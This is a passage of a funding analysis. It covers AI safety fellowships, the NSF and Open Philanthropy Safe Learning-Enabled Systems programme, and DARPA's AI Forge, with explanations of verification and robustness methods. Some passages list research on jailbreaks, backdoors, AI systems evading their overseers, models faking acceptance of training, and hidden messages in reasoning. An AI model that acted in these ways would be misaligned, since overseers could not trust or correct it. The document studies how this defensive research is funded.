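Aditi Raghunathan posted her certified defence against adversarial examples at least four months before she received her fellowship in May 2018. As a fellow, she worked on stronger proofs and helped show that robust training benefits from unlabelled images. Adding 500,000 of them to a standard set of small photographs raised accuracy under attack by more than five percentage points. She is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

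Ruth Fong, in the same class, had been working on interpretability at Oxford for at least a year. In 2017 she and her supervisor, Andrea Vedaldi, published a method that looks for the smallest part of a picture that, when blurred, makes a classifier lose confidence in its label. She refined the method during the fellowship and then went to teach at Princeton. There she helped run experiments in which people trusted predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong.

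The 2019 class included Julius Adebayo, who had led the experiment showing that some explanations barely changed when he scrambled a network's internal numbers. His later studies at MIT found that explanations often failed to reveal that a model was relying on an irrelevant cue when the user didn't already suspect it. He then co-founded Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start.

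Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow at Berkeley, was also already well established. In 2019, he and Thomas Dietterich had published a widely used robustness test that applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, to photographs. After the award, he led the team behind MMLU, which tests language models in 57 subjects, and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which later provided computing power for the Carnegie Mellon jailbreak paper.

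Collin Burns came closest to being a newcomer, because he had not yet started his doctorate when he won his fellowship in 2021. Even so, he had published a method for interpreting black-box models as an undergraduate and had worked with Hendrycks on MMLU. In December 2022 he and three colleagues reported a way to look for what a language model treats as true, whatever it writes. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a small classifier on its internal values. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the two versions being true, training minimises

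[*p* − (1 − *q*)]² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the classifier from assigning 50 per cent to everything. Training doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct. Averaged over six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that the method doesn't reliably find knowledge, because it can pick up other features that happen to differ between the two versions. Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic.

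Adam Gleave's award probably changed his research least. He was in the fifth year of his doctorate at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class, so the standard terms would have covered him for a few months unless the foundation renewed them. In 2019 he had shown that a simulated player can make its opponent fail by moving in strange ways. According to his profile in the announcement, he was already checking whether systems better than any human had the same weakness, so the award can't have prompted that project. He and his team found that they did, and the team's program eventually beat a superhuman Go program in more than 97 per cent of games. Gleave now runs FAR AI, which he co-founded in 2022.

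All six had published on interpretability or robustness before their awards, so by the track-record test the fellowship supported existing researchers rather than bringing in new ones. The same is true of several others. Maksym Andriushchenko, for example, had already worked on adversarial robustness in Matthias Hein's group at Tübingen and co-developed a standard ranking of defences.

At least two of the 22 fellows whose profiles mentioned neither field later moved into robustness. In 2020 Ethan Perez was studying how to train systems to answer questions that people can't. Two years later, he and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would provoke another, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. He then joined Anthropic, where he has led research on adversarial robustness. Stanislav Fort, from the same class, was applying machine learning to physics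 and studying how networks learn. By 2024 he had published attacks on language models' internal activations and a defence for image classifiers.

Perez switched while he was still a student, so the fellowship may have given him room to explore. But DeepMind hosted the work and paid for the computing, and its researchers were already interested in the problem. Fort's papers came out at least three years after his award. Many of the other 20 went on to do different work. Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat top professionals, later worked on reasoning at OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere.

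### Students who already had funding

*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021), the announcement of the last round, invited students who already had funding to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. Few funders would write this if they thought money was the main obstacle. Some fellows did have other support. Open Philanthropy noted in 2019 that Lydia Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, and introduced Clare Lyle in 2020 as a Rhodes Scholar. Hendrycks and Perez each acknowledged both the NSF's graduate fellowship and Open Philanthropy's in their papers, and Raghunathan also had a fellowship from Google.

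Students without an outside award usually have funding too, because leading US computer science departments normally cover doctoral students' tuition and pay them a stipend from teaching budgets or supervisors' grants. Most fellows would therefore have done a doctorate anyway, probably at the same university, so *p* in the earlier formula was close to one for them.

If supervisors would otherwise have paid for these students, much of the fellowship money in effect went to the supervisors. A student on Cihang Xie's grant appears to have cost about $57,000 a year. At that rate, a fellow with four years left would have saved a supervisor about $228,000, which could pay for another student to work on any topic.

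For four of the six, the fellowship may partly have replaced other Open Philanthropy money, because the saving went to a group the foundation was already funding. Raghunathan's supervisor, Percy Liang, had a grant from the foundation, as did Jacob Steinhardt, who co-supervised Hendrycks and worked with Burns. Gleave belonged to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which the foundation had supported since 2016.

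The award could still have mattered by giving students more freedom. A student paid from a professor's DARPA contract has to help do the contracted work, while a fellow can refuse it, or move to another group and keep the stipend. This freedom probably made little difference to Raghunathan or Hendrycks, whose supervisors wanted to work on robustness anyway. It would have mattered more to a student whose supervisor had no interest in AI safety. Such a student's publications might show a change of direction after the award, as Perez's do.

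Open Philanthropy also wanted to create a community, and until 2021 it planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could discuss their work and meet other researchers. The pandemic must have disrupted these for the 2020 and 2021 classes, and the 2022 announcement no longer mentions them. Some connections, such as the one between Hendrycks and Burns, predated the awards. A community may have kept people interested in AI safety when their departments weren't, but publications can't show whether it did.

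The award is also valuable as a signal. In the four classes with published figures, Open Philanthropy chose between 1 and 5 per cent of applicants. An award that selective helps when a student applies for jobs or asks a sceptical department to take a subject seriously. Employers learn less from it about someone like Hendrycks, whose papers were already well known.

The programme may have had its widest influence on people it turned down. The first four rounds drew more than 1,100 applications, and by the end each applicant had to write about catastrophic risks from AI. Some must have been thinking seriously about the subject for the first time. Nobody has published what the unsuccessful applicants did next, but if even 2 per cent of applicants changed their research as a result, that would be about 22 people, more than the 19 fellows who mentioned interpretability or robustness.

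### Government fellowships

NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program and the Defense Department's National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship also fund students instead of projects. The table shows both programs as of about 2020.

| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | NSF Graduate Research Fellowship | NDSEG Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fellows a year | 5 to 11 | About 2,000 | At most a few hundred |
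| Who could apply | AI doctoral students anywhere | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents near the start of graduate study | US citizens and nationals early in a doctorate |
| Support | Up to five years: $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, tuition | Three years: $34,000 stipend, $12,000 to the university | Up to three years: similar stipend to Open Philanthropy's, tuition |
| Who chose | Foundation staff with outside advisers | Panels of scientists | Expert reviewers and military research offices |
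| Topic | AI, with a link to catastrophic risk | Any science or engineering field NSF supports | Fields of interest to the military |

Once chosen, a government fellow had about as much freedom as an Open Philanthropy fellow. NSF judges applicants on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and doesn't require them to have a view on AI risk. Fellows can change topic and take the award to another US university. For its 2021 awards, NSF announced an emphasis on AI, but also on quantum information and all kinds of computationally intensive research.

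The government's main advantage is size. NSF named roughly 10,000 graduate fellows in the five years in which Open Philanthropy named 41. If only one in 200 NSF fellows worked on interpretability or robustness, there would have been 50, more than twice as many as worked on those topics in Open Philanthropy's classes. The true share is unknown because NSF records only a broad field for each fellow, but examples are easy to find. Steinhardt had an NSF fellowship when he worked on certified defences, as did one author of the interpretability paper with nine funders.

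Open Philanthropy could fund students whom the government fellowships excluded. Eleven of its 41 fellows were studying outside the United States, at universities such as Oxford, ETH Zurich and Cambridge, where neither government fellowship could have paid for them. Most foreign students at US universities couldn't apply for one either, and students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science. NSF would also have rejected someone as far into a doctorate as Gleave. For these groups, the foundation's money is less likely to have replaced government money, though universities, companies and other governments fund such students too.

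Open Philanthropy expected to spend an average of about $212,000 on each fellow, compared with about $138,000 for three years of NSF support. The difference is probably mostly because Open Philanthropy's fellowships lasted longer and covered full tuition. The $212,000 doesn't include money from the Future of Life Institute, which paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows.

### What the evaluations found

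Few people have tried to evaluate the fellowship. Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted, and who knew something about AI safety, to compare the nine larger grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. He asked them to judge what each grant had changed, allowing that a project might have found other money. This is close to additionality as defined here.

The participants first compared pairs of grants, then estimated the value of every grant again relative to one year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave ranges that were supposed to be 90 per cent likely to contain the true value, but in many cases one person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, most of the group's ranges overlapped, though Sempere accepts that social pressure may have contributed.

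Opinions of the fellowship itself differed widely at first. One participant attributed 71 per cent of the nine grants' total value to a grant for AI governance research at Oxford and 21 per cent to scholarships for two students, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. The other seven grants, including the fellowship, shared about 8 per cent. Open Philanthropy put the cost of the two scholarships at $159,000, about an eighth of the cost of the fellowship class. Another participant credited the fellows with relevant work on interpretability and unusual inputs, and rated the class far above most of the other grants, but thought the money had been less necessary than some of the alternatives. Each participant spent only two or three hours on all nine grants, so these are informed impressions, useful mainly for showing how little participants agreed before they talked to each other.

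Open Philanthropy also surveyed about 200 people in late 2020 to learn what had influenced their careers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes them as doing, or interested in, longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. By one measure, they attributed about 40 per cent of their impact to organisations and about 30 per cent to direct contact with particular people. That offers some support for a programme built around a community. But the published summary gives no separate result for the fellowship. Respondents had also first come across the ideas at an average age of 20, so many people like them would have been interested before they were old enough to apply for a doctorate.

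The sample was also bound to favour successful cases. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew and considered promising, so anyone who had lost interest, or never become interested, was unlikely to take part. Rose acknowledges this, and thinks most of the reported influences date from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes only the first class of fellows.

If Open Philanthropy kept its rankings of applicants, an evaluator could compare the last few people chosen with the first few rejected. This would be a fairer comparison because the two groups should have been similar in ability and interest. NSF publishes the names of applicants who receive an honourable mention for its own fellowship, which makes a similar comparison possible. Open Philanthropy has published only the names of those it chose.

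Open Philanthropy's 2022 class of fellows was its last. It stopped taking applications and paused the programme until further notice, but continued to fund graduate study through a broader scheme called Career Development and Transition. The Future of Life Institute continued its own doctoral fellowship, with a different rule for students who had already started their PhDs. According to *Technical PhD Fellowships*, these students are eligible if they would not otherwise have funding for research on AI's existential risks. This condition makes the money more likely to change what a student does, though it would have excluded some of Open Philanthropy's best-known fellows. The institute is not taking applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, according to its *Fellowships*.

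## What did the joint NSF and Open Philanthropy programme fund?

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,000,000 for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a programme that NSF opened to applicants in February 2023. NSF would pass the money on to projects looking for ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the robustness laboratories and doctoral students described so far, but the foundation left the choice of SLES projects to NSF.

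NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). That total seems to include Open Philanthropy's money, because grantees had to acknowledge that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures partly funded their work. If so, NSF's own share was $15 million. Good Ventures is listed as a separate partner, but it pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the listing probably doesn't reflect additional money.

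A learning-enabled system has a machine-learning component, as in a car whose camera software has learned to recognise pedestrians. Researchers could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make up to five of the smaller awards and four of the larger after each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. At the maximum amounts, the nine awards in each round would total $10 million, half the budget.

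NSF ran the peer review and made every decision. The two philanthropic partners could observe the process and see information about the proposals, including panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. Their employees couldn't take part in an application, even by writing a letter of support. NSF also agreed to share information from the grantees' annual and final reports.

### What applicants had to prove

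NSF wanted evidence that a whole system was safe "end to end", which is a higher standard than most robustness research tries to meet. Suppose a hospital robot uses a neural network to estimate its distance from people. A researcher might prove that small changes to the camera image can't shift the estimate by more than ten centimetres, but the robot could still hit someone if its brakes respond late. An end-to-end claim would be that the robot never touches a moving person, as long as nobody in the corridor walks faster than two metres a second.

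Applicants had to state such a claim in plain English, explain why it was critical and list the assumptions about the environment on which it depended. They also had to provide a way to establish how far the claim held, and to validate it through simulation, prototypes or tests on real equipment. The larger awards required experiments on an actual system, and NSF would return any proposal that lacked them without review.

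The call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, including adversarial robustness, on which Open Philanthropy had already spent millions. NSF probably left this research out because its long-standing cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, could fund it. The call also excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of greater accuracy.

The programme covered interpretability research. NSF wrote that safety might sometimes require new ways of reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that external testing would miss. Chris Olah had made nearly the same argument in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. NSF's list of undesirable behaviour also included "competently achieving unintended objectives", very close to the risk the foundation had described in 2021. These passages seem to reflect the foundation's influence, although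 NSF's own computer scientists could have written them.

### The eleven projects of the first round

By the end of 2023, NSF had announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, two more than it had planned, at an average of just under $1 million each. The table groups the projects by main topic, based on NSF's summaries. Distribution shift means that a system encounters conditions unlike those in its training data, and reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from rewards.

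| Universities | Planned research | Main topic |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and self-driving cars, and intervening when needed | Autonomous systems |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Letting autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes | Autonomous systems |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Connecting a system's design with safety monitoring during use | Autonomous systems |
| Virginia | Stress-testing self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios | Autonomous systems |
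| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Verifying the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments | Autonomous systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Adding safety guarantees to reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning that meets precise safety specifications | Reinforcement learning |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike the training data | Distribution shift |
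| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keeping power systems safe during rare events | Distribution shift |
| Harvard | Theoretical assurances and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT | Generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing limits on what a model generates | Generative models |

The categories overlap, since researchers often use reinforcement learning to control robots. But nine of the 11 projects are clearly about keeping a system safe in unusual conditions, so they are robustness research that doesn't involve an attacker. NSF described none of them as interpretability research. Princeton's project comes closest, because its title refers to a "maximally symbolic" supervisor, and explicit symbols and rules are easier to read than a neural network's parameters.

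The requirement for end-to-end evidence may explain why. A control engineer with a robot has a safety claim to validate and equipment to test it on, while a researcher studying how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence has neither. NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, so it isn't known whether interpretability researchers applied and were rejected or never applied.

At the University of Pennsylvania, one of the reinforcement learning projects takes its name partly from conformal prediction, a way of putting a reliable margin around a model's guesses. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Researchers compare its predictions with what happened in *n* test cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error in position

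*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the next case comes from the same conditions as the tests, its error will be no larger than the *k*th smallest test error with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 test cases and an α of 10 per cent, *k* is 90, so the robot would stay at least the 90th smallest error away from the predicted position. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows how the neural network works, but it can fail if the tests used adults in a corridor and the next pedestrian is a running child. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's investigators and outside experts, acknowledges that statistical guarantees are brittle when conditions change.

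Penn's other project is about choosing training data. Its researchers want to identify "safety-rich data", according to the GRASP Lab, the university's robotics laboratory. A four-legged robot spends most of its time walking on flat ground, but it learns little about avoiding falls from recordings of this. A few minutes of recordings on ice might be more useful than many hours on a pavement.

The Illinois and South Carolina team extended Simplex, which pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over before the system can leave its safe limits. The team planned a version that could use learned controllers and cope with unforeseen obstacles. Naira Hovakimyan leads the team. Her colleague in South Carolina is a former postdoc from her laboratory, as Tucker wrote for the University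 of Illinois, so the two had worked together before the programme.

### A method with earlier sponsors

The Nebraska and Augusta project is a good case for the timing and track-record tests, because its main method has a traceable history. FindGrants, which reproduces the award's abstract, describes a plan to give both a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is safe and a numerical measure of how safe it is. The method begins by writing all the inputs that a neural network might receive as

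*c* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₘ*v*ₘ.

Here *c* is a typical input, each *v* is a direction in which the input can vary, and the α values have limits. Researchers call the resulting set a star. A program tracks the star through the network. The network's multiplications and additions change *c* and the *v*s but not the α values. Wherever a unit could be either on or off, the program splits the star in two. At the output, it checks whether any permitted α values lead to an unsafe result, which gives the yes-or-no answer. If the α values also follow known probability distributions, the program can calculate how likely an unsafe result is.

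The investigators planned to combine this with a language for describing events over time, so they could check statements such as "the car stays in its lane until it reaches the junction". They would then test it on F1Tenth cars, which are a tenth of normal size.

Hoang-Dung Tran, who leads the project, and Weiming Xiang at Augusta had both worked with Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt University. In 2020 they and their colleagues presented NNV, a program that uses stars to verify neural networks. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme supported that work. Tran and researchers at Toyota presented the probabilistic version in May 2023, the month the first SLES proposals were due. The joint programme then funded its extension to events over time and to whole vehicles.

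### What DARPA and NSF were already funding

DARPA called for proposals under Assured Autonomy in August 2017, more than five years before the joint programme, and already used the term "learning-enabled". Regulators usually certify aircraft software before it enters service and assume that it will behave as it did in tests. That assumption is risky for a neural network, which may receive inputs unlike its training data. DARPA therefore wanted evidence of safety from the design stage and monitors that would check the system while it ran.

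One of the programme's test problems was TaxiNet, which came from Boeing. A neural network uses images from a camera on an aircraft to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line of the runway and which way it is pointing. A controller then uses these estimates to steer. Researchers could ask both how far off the network's estimates might be and whether the aircraft would leave the runway. The second is the kind of end-to-end question NSF later required.

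Penn worked under Assured Autonomy too. In 2018 Radoslav Ivanov, George Pappas and colleagues posted Verisig, a method for verifying a machine that a neural network controls. It uses the fact that the sigmoid *s*, a curve that many networks apply at each unit, satisfies the equation

d*s*/d*x* = *s*(1 − *s*).

Engineers already had programs that computed every state a physical system could reach from its equations of motion. The Penn group treated each unit in a network as another quantity that changes according to an equation, so it could use those programs on the network and the machine together. Pappas later became an investigator on Penn's project with Berkeley.

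NSF had also been funding closely related research through its programme on cyber-physical systems, which are machines and infrastructure controlled by software. *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems*, a page on CPS-VO, the programme's community website, describes an award to Mario Sznaier for systems that can adapt to unfamiliar situations and that researchers can still verify. The award number dates from 2020, and the award's title is almost the same as the joint programme's.

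CPS-VO also lists 133 posters from grantees of the cyber-physical systems programme. On that list, six posters outside SLES have "learning-enabled" in their titles, and four of those have award numbers from 2020 to 2022. Several SLES investigators are listed with earlier awards. Madhur Behl, who leads Virginia's stress-testing project, had one from 2020 for safe and agile autonomous systems, and Xiang had one from 2021 for trustworthy upgrades to systems that rely on machine learning. The list includes only people who presented posters, so it understates how much of this work NSF was supporting.

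NSF also funded the excluded subject elsewhere. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an award to Fanxin Kong at Notre Dame for protecting learning-enabled vehicles from security risks.

Judged by timing, track record and other funders, the projects on autonomous systems added to an existing direction of research. The two on generative models have a better claim to novelty. Their proposals were due six months after the release of ChatGPT, when NSF had few programmes designed for the safety of such systems. The UCLA and Illinois investigators already had a long record in a neighbouring field, where Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang had built some of the best-known software for proving that image classifiers are robust. Applying guarantees to models that generate text word by word was a substantial change for them, though researchers across machine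 learning were making the same change.

### The second round and what followed

Public records identify at least three awards from the second round, about a third of the number NSF had planned.

The University of Illinois received $800,000 for research on language models. Adams (2024) explains in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang want to replace human ratings of a model's answers with measures that a computer can calculate. They use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. If one batch of a model's answers to a question would need large changes to match another batch, the model may be inconsistent. Because a model can also be consistently wrong, they planned to compare its answers with documents from the internet as well. They would test their methods with LMFlow, open-source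 software that Zhang's group had already released.

Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech received $400,000 for his part of a collaborative project. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* calls it the university's first SLES grant. The project combines model-based and model-free learning, using tools from control theory and formal methods. Vamvoudakis already had an NSF award on adversarial learning, with an award number from 2022. He is also part of a $6.7 million NASA project on safe learning for aviation, according to Georgia Tech. George Mason University's award is for testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions.

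Two of these three projects are about autonomous systems and one is about generative models. None is about interpretability. The sample is too small to show whether the mix of topics changed between the rounds.

The award abstracts may not identify all of the foundation's money. The Nebraska and Augusta abstract says a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy supports the research. The Georgia Tech abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, doesn't mention the foundation. NSF may have used all the philanthropic money in the first round, or it may have omitted the sentence.

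NSF brought the investigators together in February 2025 at a workshop hosted by Penn's ASSET Center. According to the Center's announcement, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the organisers hoped to broaden the programme's scope. Most SLES investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the organisers also invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory. One participant was Chaowei Xiao, whose work on adversarial robustness Open Philanthropy had funded.

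The participants' research agenda included much that the programme had excluded or had not funded. One of the four working groups, which discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, recommended more work on circuits inside language models. This work might reveal what kinds of input trigger harmful behaviour, but the group warned that interpretability studies were sometimes limited to toy examples. Another group thought that a model should count as unsafe if it gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. By that standard, the X-ray classifier that relied on a metal letter would be unsafe even if it never made a mistake.

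*Science of Safe AI* argues that government should fund this research because companies struggle to profit from safety and so give it less priority. Its contributors were mostly academics who stood to benefit from such funding. The argument is plausible for university-funded work on verifying power systems, but weaker for interpretability, which large AI companies were already studying.

The programme has closed, and NSF lists it as archived. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* gives an archive date of February 2024, a month after the second deadline. The closure seems to have been routine, since the call had limited the programme to fiscal years 2023 and 2024. NSF has kept funding the subject outside the programme. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, for instance, describes an award to the University of Florida that runs from June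 2025 to May 2030.

It is still early to judge the results, because the Georgia Tech award runs until September 2027 and the larger second-round projects could continue into 2028. The progress reported so far is technical and gradual. Xiang (2025) described replacing one large neural network with several small ones, which are easier to verify, and rules for switching between them in *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. He also listed trustworthy ways of compressing networks. FindGrants gives July 2027 as the end date for part of that project.

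### What the foundation's $5 million bought

Supporters of joint programmes can say that Open Philanthropy put in $5 million and got $20 million worth of safety research. That is true only if NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on something else. Let *W* be the amount, in millions of dollars, that NSF would have spent on similar research without the partnership. The extra research for each dollar from the foundation is then

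(20 − *W*) / 5.

| What NSF would have spent anyway | Extra research | Extra research per foundation dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $4 |
| $10 million | $10 million | $2 |
| $15 million | $5 million | $1 |
| $20 million | $0 | $0 |

NSF's earlier awards suggest that *W* was well above zero. Many of the investigators already held grants for the safety of autonomous systems, and could have sent much the same proposals to the cyber-physical systems programme. NSF could also have paid for all of SLES with about 1 per cent of its yearly spending on AI research. But it had not set up a programme dedicated to AI safety before the foundation offered to share the cost. A value of $10 million to $15 million for *W* seems reasonable, which would mean that each dollar from the foundation added between one and two dollars of research. The multiple may have been higher for generative models,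 because researchers had fewer other places to send proposals on their safety. Congress sets NSF's budget, so any public money that the partnership attracted came out of other research.

The foundation could have funded more research by paying universities directly, because NSF's call set no special limit on overhead. At the overhead rates described earlier, $5 million in direct grants would have paid for about $4.5 million of research, compared with about $3.3 million through NSF. But NSF's staff and reviewers selected the proposals, which would have been a lot of work for a foundation with few specialists in control theory.

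In return, Open Philanthropy reached researchers it might never have found. The first round went to 15 universities, including Nebraska and Augusta, which are outside the networks of collaborators that dominated its robustness grants. It also gained official recognition for its cause, which a grant to another Stanford laboratory would not have brought. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the awards sent the research community a clear message that the agency considered safety "paramount".

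Open Philanthropy gave up control over the selection. Its ideas about hidden objectives and reverse-engineering went into the call, but the winners mostly worked on robots, vehicles and power systems. When it wanted interpretability research, it funded that work directly. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates the Harvard grant to January 2024, the month of the second SLES deadline.

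NSF took on a different risk, that a private donor would steer public money. A foundation that supplies a quarter of a budget and helps to shape the call could influence how the agency spends the rest. NSF's rules dealt with the most obvious danger by keeping the donor out of funding decisions. NSF had already used a similar arrangement with Amazon, which from 2019 shared the cost of a programme on fairness in AI but didn't choose the projects. Such rules can't remove a donor's influence over which subjects get a programme. For SLES that influence seems to have been mild, since most of the money went to communities that NSF already supported.

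The partnership also gave Open Philanthropy information about the competition that outsiders lack. It could have used the panel summaries to look for good proposals that NSF had narrowly turned down, and invited the researchers to apply to the foundation.

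## Have government programmes taken up topics that philanthropy paid for first?

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for research on technical AI safety. In June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a programme for university research on interpretability and adversarial robustness for national security. The topics of the two programmes overlap. If DARPA took its topics from work that Open Philanthropy had supported, philanthropy started lines of research that the government later expanded. But DARPA and Open Philanthropy may have listened to the same researchers, some of whom work for AI companies.

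### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy expected to spend the $40 million within five months and had much more available if the applications were good enough. The $40 million is about 11 per cent of what it committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. It sorted its 21 research areas into five groups, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for applications in three others.

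| Group | Areas | Favoured | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Jailbreaks; tests of whether untrustworthy AI systems could get past their overseers; backdoors; alternatives to adversarial training | None |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | Models that only pretend to accept their training; hidden messages in a model's written reasoning | None |
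| Model transparency | 7 | Practical uses of interpretability | Designing more transparent models |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour | None |
| Other approaches | 2 | None | Conceptual work on AI risk; new plans for aligning superintelligence |

Open Philanthropy listed more research areas under model transparency, which covers interpretability, than under any other group, but only one was a favourite. It explained that interpretability had found few real-world uses and had rarely beaten methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2021 Chris Olah had asked the foundation's applicants for rigorous explanations of small parts of a model. Four years later the foundation most wanted interpretability to help with a realistic task, such as finding adversarial inputs.

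Four of the five areas in the adversarial group were favourites. One was the search for alternatives to adversarial training, which Open Philanthropy (2025) described in its guide for applicants as generalising poorly in language models and making them less capable. A promising alternative was latent adversarial training, the subject of the $45,000 project led by Stephen Casper. It uses nearly the same formula as Mądry's group used for images:

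min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *h* + δ) ]

Here the attacker changes *h*, the values inside the model, instead of the input. Developers can therefore search for the internal state that a jailbreak would cause without having to find the words that would cause it. It is hard to choose the right limit on the change, δ. Researchers usually allow any change up to a fixed size, which includes states that no real text would produce and may exclude some that real text would. The foundation suggested allowing larger changes in directions where *h* naturally varies more.

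Another favoured topic was using a model's internal values to estimate the chance of rare misbehaviour, which ordinary testing measures poorly. If a model passes *N* random tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a company would need about three billion tests without a failure.

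The foundation's page for the call lists no winners and no breakdown of the funding by area, so a comparison with AI Forge has to rely mainly on what each funder asked for.

### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

AI Forge began as one sentence in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for a DARPA-led programme on subjects including interpretability and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models. Policy analysts had made a similar recommendation in an earlier memo published by the Federation of American Scientists. They wanted the White House science office and NSF to use the plan to make AI assurance and security a research priority.

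In January 2026 DARPA and its partners held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the main guide for research teams, the participants agreed on the challenges. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. The final list has 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend). The AI control challenges use three terms from safety research: goal misgeneralization, activation steering and representation engineering.

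In the interpretability challenges, DARPA asks for methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. It also wants to automate explanations, trace what an AI agent did over a long series of actions, and check scientific results that human experts can't easily judge. The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents that an attacker has infiltrated, systems that keep learning during use, and credible tests.

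DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies underfund them. This is doubtful for interpretability in general, which Delaney and colleagues found to be one of the most common topics in the published safety research of three large AI companies. The argument is more plausible for the military requirements, such as explanations that work for a particular kind of officer. DARPA also hopes to reduce the risk of the research so that companies will invest in it later, and it let the companies help choose the questions. If the programme succeeds, it may be hard to tell which of the resulting work companies would have paid for anyway.

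### What AI Forge pays for

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) was a request for information, which agencies use to learn what researchers can do before inviting proposals. DARPA described university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, and expected to make several awards annually. Each university could send one response, authorised by a senior official. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of an urgent national demand for the programme. They are weaker evidence than that, because a response was at most eight pages long, did not commit the university to anything, and put it on DARPA's list of interested institutions.

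A nonprofit contractor, Riverside Research, administers the competition. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, describes the process. Riverside sends the call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum and passes their submissions to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Because the awards will be subcontracts, they may be hard to trace.

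The first round had tighter limits than the original range suggested.

| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | First round of AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one award | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Up to $1.5 million, including overhead |
| Length of one project | Typically six months to two years | 12 months |
| Who could lead | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and new organisations | One team from each US university or military academy |
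| First application | 300 words | Up to five pages, with a budget estimate and a letter from the university |
| Choice of topic | 21 areas, with others possible | One of 15 challenges |

*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a US government announcement reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, puts funding for AI Forge at $40 million. It lists the money under an agreement between NSF and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but doesn't specify each side's share or the period. At $1.5 million each, $40 million would fund 26 projects, or fewer if it also has to cover computing and administration.

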